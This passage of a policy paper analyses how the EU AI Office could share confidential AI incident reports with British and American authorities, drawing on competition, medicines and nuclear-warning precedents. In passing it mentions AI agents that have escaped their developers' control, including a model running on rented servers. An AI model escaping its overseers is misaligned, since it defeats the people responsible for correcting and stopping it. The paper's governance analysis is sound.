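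The EU later made similar agreements with Canada, Japan and South Korea. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion of an Agreement* (2012) describes the lack of a way to exchange confidential information as the agreements' "major deficiency", especially in cartel cases. A company suspected of fixing prices has little reason to let a second regulator read its documents, and an AI provider whose model is attacking hospitals might be just as reluctant.

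The EU and Switzerland signed an agreement in May 2013 that partly solves this problem. It took effect in December 2014 (Martenet, *Switzerland’s Competition Law Relationship with the EU*). Under the text proposed in 2012, the two competition authorities can discuss any information they need to cooperate. They can also send each other documents without the company's consent, but only on written request and only if both are investigating the same or related conduct. Neither authority has to agree to a request.

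The Commission accepted this partly because Swiss confidentiality rules were comparable to the EU's and would give business secrets "an adequate level of protection". Article 78(5) also requires adequate protection, so the Swiss agreement is a useful precedent for how the Commission might assess whether protection is adequate. But the Commission also relied on the two authorities having similar investigative powers and penalties, which is not true of the AI Office and UK AISI.

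The EU and the United Kingdom signed a competition agreement on 25 February 2026, the first supplementary agreement to their post-Brexit trade deal (Kyle, *UK-EU Competition Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). Disputes over the trade deal had delayed the talks (Van Bael & Bellis, *EU UK Competition Cooperation Agreement signed*, 2026), and the signing came 32 months after the Commission received its negotiating mandate in June 2023. The agreement was not in force when the British government presented it to Parliament in April 2026. On the EU side, it still needed a Council decision and the European Parliament's consent (A&L Goodbody, *EU UK competition cooperation agreement is signed*, 2026). An official should check whether it has since taken effect.

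The *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2026) lets authorities share whatever their own laws allow. They need a company's written consent unless those laws permit sharing without it. EUbusiness (2026) reports that competition cases will still require consent. An AI arrangement could use the same clause with a different result, because Article 78(5) permits sharing without consent once its conditions are met.

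### Medicines

In August 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) became able to send EU authorities full reports of its inspections of medicine factories, including trade secrets. The European Medicines Agency's *Strengthening EU-US cooperation in medicine inspections* (2017) called the new commitment a "milestone". The two sides had exchanged confidential information since 2003, but the FDA had removed trade secrets from the reports before sharing them, according to the Pink Sheet, a trade publication.

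American law seems to have been at least part of the obstacle. The 2010 commitment, reproduced in the FDA's *EMA Europe*, relies on a general regulation about non-public information. The 2017 text, which the FDA also publishes, adds a specific power to share certain trade secrets with foreign governments. It also records that the head of the FDA had certified the EU authorities' "demonstrated ability" to protect these secrets.

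Full sharing therefore came 14 years after the first arrangements. *Another Brick in the Wall* (Schwartz, 2017) connects it to an older agreement, from 1998, under which the EU and the United States recognise each other's inspections. Even in 2017, the FDA had to reach a separate agreement with each EU country before that country could see unredacted reports, according to *EMA and FDA to Begin Sharing Commercially Confidential Information* (Brennan, 2017). Denmark's commitment on medicines has the same date as the EU's, while the Czech Republic's came more than three months later, according to the FDA's *Confidentiality Commitments*.

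The medicines commitments are a few pages long, and the signatories do not intend them to create legal rights or obligations. This form would suit the AI Office because it is quick, while a binding agreement would probably take much longer. In 1994 the Court of Justice held that the Commission had no power to conclude the 1991 competition agreement, so the Council had to conclude it.

A non-binding text would need support from the recipient's own law to satisfy Article 78(5). In its reciprocal commitment to the EU authorities, the FDA lists the American laws that let it keep the information secret. An AI arrangement should list the equivalent laws for each recipient. The Commission could sign a non-binding text first and seek a binding agreement later.

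### Nuclear accidents

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, and it entered into force a month later, according to the IAEA. After a catastrophe, governments can evidently agree much faster than the medicines regulators did.

The convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect safety in another country. The government responsible must then notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It must give the time and nature of the accident and, where appropriate, its exact location.

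The government must also "promptly" send whatever it knows about eight items listed in the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (reproduced by the Centre for International Law, 1986). These include the cause, the character of the release, the weather and the protective measures taken. The government updates this information as the emergency develops, so it can warn others before finishing its investigation. Recipients may use the information freely unless the sender gives it in confidence.

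The list mainly covers what neighbouring countries need to protect themselves. It omits the reactor's design and includes the cause only as far as it is relevant to the spread of radiation. A warning to hospitals could be selective in the same way. But describing an AI attack too precisely might help someone repeat it, a risk that does not arise when describing a radioactive cloud.

### Recipients and permitted uses

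An AI arrangement should name each recipient, as the EU-UK competition agreement does. That agreement covers the Competition and Markets Authority in the UK, and the Commission and 27 national authorities in the EU. If one of them changes its name or hands its work to another body, the successor takes its place as long as it still enforces competition law.

Letting a successor body inherit the arrangement automatically would be riskier for AI, because governments are still deciding what their safety institutes are for, and CAISI has already replaced the US AI Safety Institute. The Commission should therefore have to approve any successor before sharing information with it. If the recipient is a regulator that relies on a safety institute for advice, the arrangement should name both.

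The arrangement must limit what recipients may do with the information. Under the EU-UK agreement, they may use it only to enforce competition law, unless the sender consents to another use. The Swiss text also forbids using shared information to punish individuals. The FDA shares trade secrets from inspections for "civil, administrative regulatory purposes", which seems to exclude criminal and military uses.

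The main purpose of sharing information would be protection, so the permitted uses should include finding affected systems, warning their owners, fixing flaws and testing whether other models can be misused in the same way. The arrangement should forbid recipients from using the information to help a domestic developer, choose suppliers or prepare cyberattacks. Since officials cannot forget what they have read, it should also keep the method of attack from staff who do that work. The police would probably want to identify the customer who attacked the hospitals, and the AI Office could allow this case by case.

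### Security and onward disclosure

The competition agreements are a poor model for security. The EU-UK agreement lets authorities communicate by ordinary email unless they agree on something safer. That may be enough for many business documents, but a working attack on hospital software would interest foreign intelligence services and criminals. The FDA's practice of certifying a recipient's ability to protect secrets is a better model, and the Commission could also insist on a technical inspection before sharing anything.

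The security standard should depend on the document. Staff could send a list of affected products by encrypted email but keep the method of attack on isolated computers, with a record of everyone who opens it. The arrangement should also set a date for deleting the information, which the competition and medicines texts don't do.

Both the Swiss text and the EU-UK agreement require a recipient to report an accidental disclosure and discuss how to limit the harm. An AI arrangement should extend this duty to suspected theft and require a phone call within hours.

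The rules on onward disclosure should be more flexible than those in competition law. Under the EU-UK agreement, a recipient needs written approval before passing information to another authority in its own country or to a competition authority in a third country. It may never pass information to any other kind of authority in a third country. By contrast, the medicines commitments allow the EU authorities to share trade secrets with national regulators that have their own arrangements with the FDA, but the EU must keep the FDA informed.

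In the hospital example, hospital staff and the software company are among those who need the information, but they are not public authorities. Asking Brussels for permission to share it with each of them would take too long. The AI Office could mark each paragraph with the groups that may see it. A British regulator could then forward the protective advice to hospitals at once and send details of the technical flaw only to the software company.

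The list should include other governments only if the office approves them. The UK already shares information on frontier AI with Australia and Canada, and without this rule British officials might assume they could share material from Brussels with them too. In the FDA's *The United Kingdom Medicines and Healthcare Products Regulatory Agency*, the British medicines regulator promised to protect FDA information it received through the EU as strictly as information it received directly from the FDA. Any government the office approves should make a similar promise.

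### Requests from the public, courts and legislatures

No regulator can promise that its country's courts or legislature will never see a document. If a court or legislature demands shared information, the medicines commitments require the recipient to promptly tell the authority that supplied it and to try to keep the contents from becoming public. The EU authorities promise this notice only where it would not harm the judicial investigation or parliamentary inquiry.

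The EU authorities promise to rely "in good faith" on the appropriate exceptions in Regulation 1049/2001 when the public requests information. They cannot promise a refusal, because a court may order disclosure. An AI arrangement should name the equivalent exceptions in the recipient's law. It should also require the recipient to give notice before disclosing anything, and limit any compelled disclosure to what the law requires, as the EU-UK agreement does.

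These clauses would work less well for AI than for medicines. A legislature investigating an attack on hospitals might want the documents urgently, and members of the US Congress may also demand EU documents for political reasons. The AI Office can reduce this risk by letting foreign experts read the most sensitive pages on a secure screen without keeping a copy, though a court or committee might still demand their notes.

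### Notice to the provider

The precedents differ widely in how they protect companies. The EU-US competition agreements require consent before sharing, while the Swiss text allows some sharing without consent and does not require the authorities to tell the company. The FDA promises to get the owner's written authorisation before publishing EU information, unless the EU authorities confirm that the information is no longer secret, but this does not protect the company against the exchange itself.

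None of these fits an AI emergency well. If the arrangement required the provider's consent, the provider could block the warning. If it required no notice, the provider could use the SEP judgment to challenge the transfer. The best compromise is an arrangement that provides for a hearing of a few hours.

The arrangement should let the office shorten the hearing if people are in immediate danger, or withhold details from the provider that would reveal a whistleblower. Telling the provider only after sharing the information would be legally risky. If the office suspects that the provider would destroy evidence or alert the attacker, it could first send the other government a warning that contains no confidential information, then hear the provider before sending the rest.

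### An emergency procedure

An AI arrangement needs a contact point that is always available, with deputies who can approve a transfer at night. The nuclear convention already requires every country to keep a contact point available "continuously". The medicines commitments have no comparable procedure for rapid warnings. Their only emergency clause lets the EU authorities disclose FDA secrets if the FDA's commissioner has declared a relevant public health emergency.

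Both sides should agree on a warning form in advance. The eight items in the nuclear convention translate surprisingly well:

| Nuclear convention | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|
| Time, location and nature of the accident | When the danger came to light and whether it has caused harm |
| Facility or activity involved | Type of model and how users reach it |
| Cause and foreseeable development | The capability involved and whether the provider can still stop the model |
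| Characteristics of the release | Software or sector under attack |
| Weather and water conditions | Countries and organisations that use the software |
| Environmental monitoring results | Traces of an attack that defenders can look for |
| Protective measures | What the provider has done and what hospitals should do |
| Predicted behaviour of the release | How soon other people could repeat the attack |

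The form should leave out the provider's name unless the provider agrees or the recipient needs the name to stop the attack. The AI Office could fill in most of the form from a first incident report and mark the rest as unknown.

The convention imposes a duty to warn, whereas Article 78(5) only permits sharing. A non-binding arrangement cannot make sharing a duty, but the Commission could still set a target, such as sending the form within 12 hours of identifying an emergency. The trigger is also harder to define for AI. Instruments can measure radiation, but experts may disagree about whether a test result means that a model can attack real hospitals. The arrangement should therefore let the office send the form when serious cross-border harm is plausible. The convention similarly lets governments report lesser accidents voluntarily.

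### A right to suspend

Either side can end the EU-US or EU-UK competition agreement with 60 days' notice. The Swiss text sets six months, and the nuclear convention a year. These periods are too long if a recipient has just leaked a method of attack. The AI Office could stop sending documents, but this would not control what the recipient does with those it already has.

The arrangement should include a right to suspend. Suspension should take effect immediately and stop any further use or onward disclosure until the two sides have dealt with the problem. Possible grounds include a leak, a forbidden use or a change in the recipient's law. The medicines commitments already require each side to report legal changes that affect its promises. Confidentiality should continue after the arrangement ends, as it does under the EU-UK agreement.

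Governments could also use suspension as political leverage, especially in disputes between Brussels and Washington. The arrangement should therefore keep the emergency form available during a suspension, perhaps without any confidential details, so that a trade dispute does not stop hospitals from receiving a warning.

### Would providers report less?

Companies might tell the AI Office less if they expected foreign governments to read their reports. Competition policy gives this objection to sharing some support. A company that confesses to a cartel can receive a lower fine, and the EU's competition agreement with Switzerland forbids authorities to exchange such confessions without the company's written consent. The negotiators presumably did not want to discourage companies from confessing.

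The main reply is that Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents. A company that hid one to keep it from the British government would break EU law and risk a fine. Factory inspections are also compulsory, but FDA inspectors write the reports on them, while AI providers write their own incident reports. A provider could therefore meet the deadline with a vague account, or be slow to conclude that its model was involved. Getting full reports of near misses and of incidents with unreleased models is harder still, because the duty to report them is weaker or disputed.

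The legal duty to report therefore makes it unlikely that providers will stop reporting, but it does less to keep their reports candid. Predictable terms for sharing help with candour. In an emergency, officials will want to warn other governments even if no arrangement exists, and they would then have to improvise. Under an arrangement, the provider would know in advance who might read its report, what they could do with it and how to object.

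The Commission could go further and forbid recipients from fining a provider based on its shared reports. It could also treat voluntary reports of near misses like cartel confessions, sharing them in full only with the provider's consent. It could still reserve the right to send the facts on the emergency form. Foreign safety institutes would lose some technical detail about attacks that nearly succeeded, but that may be worth accepting if providers would otherwise not report those attacks.

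## Sharing with the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom is one of the most likely partners for a confidentiality arrangement on AI. It has an experienced safety institute, and its government wants closer ties with the EU. At a summit on 20 November 2026, the two sides agreed to launch a digital partnership that may cover AI safety, but they left most of its contents to be decided later.

### What the November summit agreed

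The Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026) describes the EU and the UK as "strategically important partners, facing shared threats". The trade association techUK highlights paragraph 54 of the statement in *What does the EU-UK Summit Joint Statement mean for tech?* The paragraph commits both sides to a Digital Partnership that "could cover" artificial intelligence, "including AI security and safety". It could also cover secure connectivity, critical technologies such as quantum computing, digital wallets and credentials, trust services, online safety and multilateral cooperation.

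AI safety is therefore only a possible subject of the digital partnership. According to techUK, the two sides intend to launch the partnership early in 2027, but ITPro's *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* reports that they have yet to confirm its structure and function. The Cabinet Office's *UK/EU Summit 2026* (2026) page has explainers on food trade, emissions trading and a youth scheme, but none on the digital partnership.

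The leaders made firmer promises on cybersecurity. In paragraph 30, they commit to improving their awareness of threats, holding exercises and coordinating their responses. techUK welcomes this as a pledge to share more information, though the passage it quotes does not specify what information the two sides would exchange or how quickly.

The EU and the UK may settle some of this at their next Cyber Dialogue, in December. The post-Brexit trade deal provides for these meetings, and officials have held three since December 2023, according to the European Parliament research note *EU-UK digital cooperation* (Niestadt, 2026). Officials use them to exchange views on threats and coordinate responses to attacks. An annual meeting is no help during an emergency, but it would be a good place to agree on whom each side should contact in one.

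The leaders were more specific about sharing information in other fields. According to The Brussels Times' *EU-UK summit unlocks youth exchange plan and emissions trade breakthrough*, they promised to share more information on sanctions evasion and on Russia's "shadow fleet", the ships that help it get around sanctions. A planned dialogue on economic security is to cover early warning of supply disruptions. The paragraph on the digital partnership contains no similar promise about dangerous AI models.

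Negotiators therefore still have to decide almost everything that Article 78(5) requires, including who would receive confidential information and how they would protect it. The partnership might not produce an arrangement soon. The EU's digital partnership with Singapore dates from February 2023, and the arrangement on AI safety came 21 months later. At that pace, a British arrangement would follow in late 2028.

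However, the Commission does not have to wait for the partnership. In May 2024 its digital department, which contains the AI Office, signed an administrative arrangement with Ofcom, the British communications regulator. Niestadt explains that the arrangement supports the enforcement of each side's law on online platforms through joint training, expert dialogues and studies on issues such as the protection of children. Most of that work does not require companies' secrets, so the arrangement is weak evidence of how the Commission would protect them. But it shows that the department can reach an agreement directly with a British regulator.

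### What each side could offer

UK AISI knows how frontier models behave because it tests them. In April 2026 it found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) quotes Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, as saying that many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from UK AISI's work. Thurnherr and colleagues credit UK AISI with great progress on tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which they think could help the AI Office and the companies it supervises.

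The AI Office has the documents and incident reports that companies must provide by law. In the hospital example, it would know from the provider's report that a customer had begun using the model to attack real hospitals. UK AISI would not learn this from a test it ran before the model's release, but its staff might be able to find out whether rival models could carry out the same attack and whether the provider's new safeguards stopped it.

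Information would probably flow more easily from the EU to the UK than in the other direction. Companies show UK AISI their models voluntarily, and they might stop if it passed their secrets to the AI Office, which can fine them. The institute would therefore need a developer's consent before sending the office most of its unpublished results. It could more safely offer its testing tools, its general findings and its opinion of a report that the office had received.

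### The Oxford brief

In March 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published an outline by Thurnherr and colleagues of how the two bodies could work together. It describes four levels of engagement. In collaboration, staff from both bodies solve a problem together. In coordination, each body adapts its work to the other's so that their results are compatible and they avoid duplication. In communication, they exchange information without expecting each other to change what they do. In separation, they work independently because the matter is sensitive, priorities differ or cooperation would take too many resources.

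The brief applies these levels to 15 or so activities. Three of them bear directly on emergencies:

| Activity | Collaboration | Coordination | Communication | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Build a common registry | Align definitions and reporting standards | Share incidents that companies report to either side | Monitor highly sensitive incidents alone |
| Running evaluations | Test models together after release | Agree who tests which systems | Share testing tools | Run tests that need sensitive information or access alone |
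| Risk estimates | Pool resources | Divide up the unanswered questions | Share estimates and the reasoning behind them | Keep back estimates that involve proprietary data |

For incident reports, the brief mainly recommends communication and a guide to help the two bodies interpret each other's reports, since they may define an "incident" differently. For evaluations, it recommends coordination, starting with a memorandum of understanding. It also proposes paying researchers to spend time in both offices, which could help in an emergency because officials find it easier to phone someone they have worked with.

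Under the brief's criteria, a new report of an attack on hospitals would often be too sensitive to share. The AI Office would have to split the report and send UK AISI only the warning and the protective advice.

It could be worth aligning definitions soon. If the incident-reporting law that the British government is considering used the AI Act's categories, a company could send nearly the same report to both authorities, and the AI Office would have less need to forward anything. But British ministers may resist copying an EU law. In the summit statement, quoted by ITPro, the two sides speak of cooperating on science and technology while "safeguarding our regulatory autonomy".

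### The dispute over access in September 2026

The UK's access to American models depends partly on the US government. Earlier in 2026, it blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

UK AISI nonetheless tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but it did not get Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a September letter to a parliamentary committee and wrote that the institute's "trusted relationships" still let it test a range of the most important models, as Mint reports. Anthropic had told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express.

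On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI. A senior American official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". Anthropic declined to comment. In its announcement of Mythos 5.1, it had written that it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access "as quickly as possible".

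In October, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that UK AISI was testing "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name all the models, according to the Indian Express. The reported White House request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so testing a Google model does not show that UK AISI had obtained Mythos 5.1. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the institute's access resumed after 17 days. Narayan was confident about testing the latest models but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

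### What the dispute means for sharing

If the US government can delay British tests, the UK government has more reason to want the AI Office's documents. But the documents could help only with models the office knows about, and it probably knew as little about Mythos 5.1 as the UK government did.

The documents would be more useful if a company released a model in the EU while UK AISI was still waiting for special access. The institute could probably buy an ordinary account and test the public version, but safeguards might hide what the model can do. The provider's model report would help show this, but it may arrive three weeks after release, when the American review might already be over.

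Incident reports would probably be more valuable than model reports, because UK AISI could test a model thoroughly and still not know that someone had used it to attack a hospital in Lyon.

The dispute also makes company waivers, one of the ways to avoid Article 78(5), less useful. A company that has agreed to keep a model from UK AISI is unlikely to sign a waiver letting the AI Office send the institute its test results. A waiver signed in advance would help, as long as the company did not withdraw it.

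The United States might object even to a summary without confidential information, since its stated aim was to protect American systems before partners saw the models. The objection would be weaker during an attack. British hospitals cannot wait for an American review if someone is already breaking into their servers, and a list of signs of intrusion would give the United Kingdom much less than access to the model would.

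### Can the UK keep the information secret?

The UK's classified-information agreement with the EU already covers material that the Commission can properly classify. For other confidential information, the most useful British law is probably the Official Secrets Act 1989. Under section 3, a civil servant or government contractor who discloses confidential information from another state or an international organisation without authority commits a crime if the disclosure is damaging. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. This would help the Commission argue that even a non-binding memorandum with the UK guarantees confidentiality, because British officials could be prosecuted for leaking the information.

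Sharing personal data with the United Kingdom should cause few problems. In December 2025 the Commission renewed its decisions that British data protection is essentially equivalent to the EU's. The decisions, which do not cover trade secrets, expire on 27 December 2031, according to Niestadt. The AI Office could therefore send the UK an incident report containing a person's name without special data transfer safeguards, though a whistleblower's identity would still need the stronger protection described earlier.

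A larger worry is the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which lets anyone request information from British public authorities. UK AISI is part of the technology department, so the act applies to it. Several exemptions could protect a report from Brussels:

- **Section 27** covers confidential information from another state or an international organisation. It applies for as long as the terms on which the UK obtained the information require secrecy, so a written arrangement would strengthen it.
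- **Section 41** covers information whose release would be a breach of confidence that someone could sue over.
- **Section 43** covers trade secrets and information whose release would harm commercial interests.

Sections 27 and 43 are subject to a public interest test, so the department must release the information unless the case for secrecy is stronger. Section 41 has no separate test, but judges consider the public interest when they decide whether a breach of confidence has occurred. The EU law exception for international relations is stricter because it has no public interest test.

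The act would probably let the department withhold a working method of attack, since releasing it could endanger patients. An old report showing that a provider had ignored warnings would be harder to withhold after an attack, particularly if the provider had fixed the flaw. A requester can also appeal to the information regulator and then to a tribunal, so the department could not promise Brussels the outcome of a request.

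Courts can order disclosure too. In 2010 the Court of Appeal ordered the publication of seven paragraphs about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee, although they summarised intelligence that the United States had given Britain in confidence. The judges relied heavily on the fact that an American court had already published similar findings. Parliament restricted this kind of case in 2013, and ministers can now block some disclosures by certifying that they would harm national security or international relations. This gives the AI Office's information more protection, but only in certain proceedings and only if a minister agrees to issue a certificate.

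The House of Commons can vote to demand government papers. It did so in 2018 for the legal advice on Brexit, and MPs found the government in contempt before it published the advice. Such votes are uncommon, but a major attack on hospitals could easily lead to one. The arrangement should therefore commit ministers to offer MPs a confidential briefing first and to consult the EU before releasing any of its documents.

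### The Five Eyes problem

The UK shares intelligence with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand in the Five Eyes alliance. In the alliance's founding agreement of 1946, the UK and the United States agreed to exchange intercepted communications without restriction, except where both agreed otherwise. The agreement gives the United States no claim to a provider's incident report, which is not an intercepted communication. But the British officials who would use the report may work closely with American colleagues every day.

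The AI Office could not easily keep the information away from those officials. The National Cyber Security Centre, the British body best placed to help hospitals defend themselves, is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. British departments can also generally share information with one another unless a law or a duty of confidence prevents it. Excluding GCHQ entirely would exclude some of the people most likely to stop the attack.

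How much it matters if the United Kingdom passes information on to the United States depends on the information. Few people in Brussels would object if American hospitals were also told which servers to disconnect. A French company would be more worried if its unpublished test results reached Washington, where they might help an American rival. Details of how an attack works pose another danger, because British intelligence could exploit the software flaws they reveal. GCHQ has acknowledged since 2018 that it keeps some flaws secret for intelligence purposes, although it says it normally prefers to have them fixed. The arrangement should forbid the United Kingdom from keeping flaws secret for this purpose if it learns about them from the AI Office.

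Intelligence agencies commonly ask for the originator's permission before passing its information to another country. The AI Office could rely on that custom by marking each document with the countries that may see it, but it would have few ways to check whether British officials complied. The best protection is to withhold the method of attack unless British experts need it to defend a system or help fix the flaw.

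### Which British body should receive it?

The clearest legal obstacle is still that UK AISI may not be a "regulatory authority", since it cannot make or enforce rules. Its funding does not make it a regulator, even though Bloomberg, cited by Stan, calls it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

The Commission could name regulators instead, but the right one would depend on the danger. Britain's 2018 network security regulations make the health secretary the responsible authority for hospitals in England, so the health department could plausibly qualify in the hospital example. The medicines regulator might be the better choice if the software counted as a medical device. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, could receive some warnings about biological risks.

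An escaped model running on rented servers would fit this scheme less well. The data protection regulator oversees cloud companies' network security, but no British regulator is responsible for the model itself. The Commission would have to argue that the data protection regulator needed the information, even though UK AISI would understand it best.

Each of these regulators could ask UK AISI for advice if the arrangement let them send it the relevant parts of a report immediately. The two sides could prepare this without waiting for a new British law. They would need to rehearse it so that a health official who receives a warning at midnight knows whom to call at UK AISI and what the arrangement allows them to send.

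The incident-reporting law that ministers are considering could provide a simpler solution by making UK AISI more like a regulator. It could also make it a criminal offence to disclose companies' incident reports and similar reports from abroad. The UK could then give the EU a much firmer promise of secrecy, because section 44 of the Freedom of Information Act exempts information that another law forbids an authority to disclose, with no public interest test.

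## Sharing with the United States

The US government probably needs the AI Office's information less than the British government does, because most of the leading developers are American and several already show their models to the US government before release. The United States is also a more difficult partner than the United Kingdom. Since 2025 its government and Congress have attacked the EU's digital rules, and a congressional committee has published an unreleased Commission decision and thousands of pages of other documents about the Commission's dealings with technology companies.

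### Which American body should receive the information?

CAISI has the expertise to understand a report on a dangerous model. But like UK AISI, it has no power over companies and may not count as a "regulatory authority" under Article 78(5). Its link to the EU is also uncertain. In April 2024, during the Biden administration, EU and US officials discussed regular dialogues on AI safety between the responsible agencies, according to the technology industry association CCIA (2024). CAISI has since replaced the US institute that existed then.

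The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. It could get a warning to the president's staff quickly, but it has no regulatory power over AI companies. The office also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from UK AISI.

The cybersecurity agency CISA has closer ties to the hospitals. It can issue binding directives, but only to civilian federal agencies. A 2022 law also requires it to write rules under which operators of critical infrastructure must report cyberattacks, and such rules would strengthen the case for considering it a regulator. CISA already has a working arrangement with ENISA, which makes it the easiest of these bodies to reach with technical advice.

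The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is clearly a regulator. In October 2026 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It has also worked with the European Commission on competition cases for decades.

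The FTC's power to punish companies is a drawback here. It is already investigating two of the main providers, so it could hardly promise not to fine them on the basis of shared reports.

| Body | Is it a regulator? | Experience with secrets | Link to Brussels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Probably not | Tests unreleased models, sometimes in classified settings | Talks planned in 2024, current status unclear |
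| ONCD | No | Works with classified information | None known |
| CISA | Partly | Handles reports of attacks and software flaws | Working arrangement with ENISA |
| FTC | Yes | Holds companies' secrets from its investigations | Competition agreements with the Commission |

If the hospital software counted as a medical device, the FDA might be a better formal recipient than any of the four. It regulates such devices and already exchanges confidential information about medicines with EU authorities. It would need a new arrangement for AI, and that arrangement could let it consult CISA and CAISI.

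American law offers some of the guarantees that Article 78(5) requires. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' secrets without legal authority, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and classified information from disclosure. Under the US SAFE WEB Act of 2006, the FTC can also refuse to release a foreign agency's material to the public if that agency asked for confidentiality. Congress last extended that act to September 2027, so officials should check whether it is still in force. Neither the 2006 act nor the Freedom of Information Act allows an agency to withhold documents from Congress, which matters because of what one committee has done with documents about the Commission.

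### What developers already give the US government

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems, decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls this choice significant because it puts an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial AI. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), says the process may build on CAISI's evaluations.

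The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model in development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access.

The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for new models, but Ropes & Gray warn that companies may come to feel obliged to take part.

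If a developer does take part, the US government may get the model itself a month before any outside partner, while the AI Office may not get the full model report until three weeks after release. In the slowest case, US agencies would therefore have been able to test the model for seven weeks before the AI Office saw the developer's full results.

Classification could also keep some findings out of a developer's own reports to the AI Office, because the company cannot report a weakness that the NSA found but did not disclose to it. The US government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate", and the law firm Wilson Sonsini warns that developers may learn little about how the government evaluated their models.

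The framework might limit what the US government can offer in return for the AI Office's information. Access comes with "use, and nondisclosure requirements" to protect the developer. Depending on how agencies write these terms, CAISI might need the developer's permission before telling the AI Office what it found. The order does not provide for informing foreign governments.

The Treasury, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and ONCD, was to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find and confirm software flaws and coordinate the distribution of fixes. CISA's tasks include helping rural hospitals get cybersecurity tools. If the AI Office sent CISA the name of the hospital software, the clearinghouse could look for the flaw and press for a fix.

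The NSA's part in the clearinghouse raises the same problem as GCHQ's role in Britain, since either agency might prefer to exploit a flaw rather than have it fixed. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The Commission could share the name of the software without restrictions, but share the method of attack only in return for a promise to use it solely for defence.

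### What could the AI Office add?

The executive order deals mainly with models' capabilities before release, and its assessments cover only cyberattacks. CAISI also looks at biological and chemical risks, but again by agreement. The AI Office would contribute most by sharing information about what happens after release. If a customer used an American model to attack a hospital in Lyon, the provider would have to report this to the AI Office within days. The provider might also tell the US government, but the order does not require it to.

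The AI Office can also compel answers. Its November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents overlap with the FTC's demands, so the US government may soon have compelled answers of its own. Both authorities would still have reason to compare the answers, because they would want to know if a company had described the same incident differently to each of them, and why.

The AI Office could offer the United States more information about developers based elsewhere. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, and CAISI has used them to test DeepSeek's models without an agreement. But published weights do not include a company's internal test results or its records of how people have misused its models. The AI Office can demand both from any provider on the EU market, though it may not yet have any from Chinese companies.

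Sharing information about Mistral, the leading French developer, would be more awkward. In December 2025, the US Trade Representative's office threatened European service companies with fees and restrictions in retaliation for EU digital rules, and named Mistral as a possible target. The Commission would understandably be reluctant to send Mistral's test results and development plans to the same government. It could still share the signs of an attack carried out with a Mistral model, because American hospitals would need only those.

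### The dispute over EU digital rules

The US government has objected directly to the EU's rules on AI. In April 2025, Bloomberg reported that the US mission in Brussels had written to the Commission to oppose the draft Code of Practice. In January 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, told a House subcommittee that the administration was pushing back against "global AI governance" at the UN, the G7 and elsewhere. He also promised to defend American companies from foreign governments' "stifling regulatory regimes" (Lima-Strong, 2026, in *Transcript*).

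Most of the conflict, however, concerns two other laws. The Digital Services Act regulates how online platforms handle content, advertising and risks to users, and the Digital Markets Act limits the market power of the largest platforms. In August 2025 Trump threatened countries with tariffs and limits on chip exports if their digital rules or taxes discriminated against American companies. *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July 2026 members of Congress urged Trump to investigate both laws under Section 301, a trade provision that can lead to tariffs.

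In December 2025 the Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act. It objected to X's sale of blue "verified" checkmarks, its incomplete archive of advertisements and its failure to give researchers access to data. Two weeks later the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced visa restrictions on people he described as agents of a "global censorship-industrial complex". *EU Decision Behind €120m Fine on Musk's X Released by US Lawmakers* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that those people included the former European commissioner Thierry Breton and four disinformation researchers.

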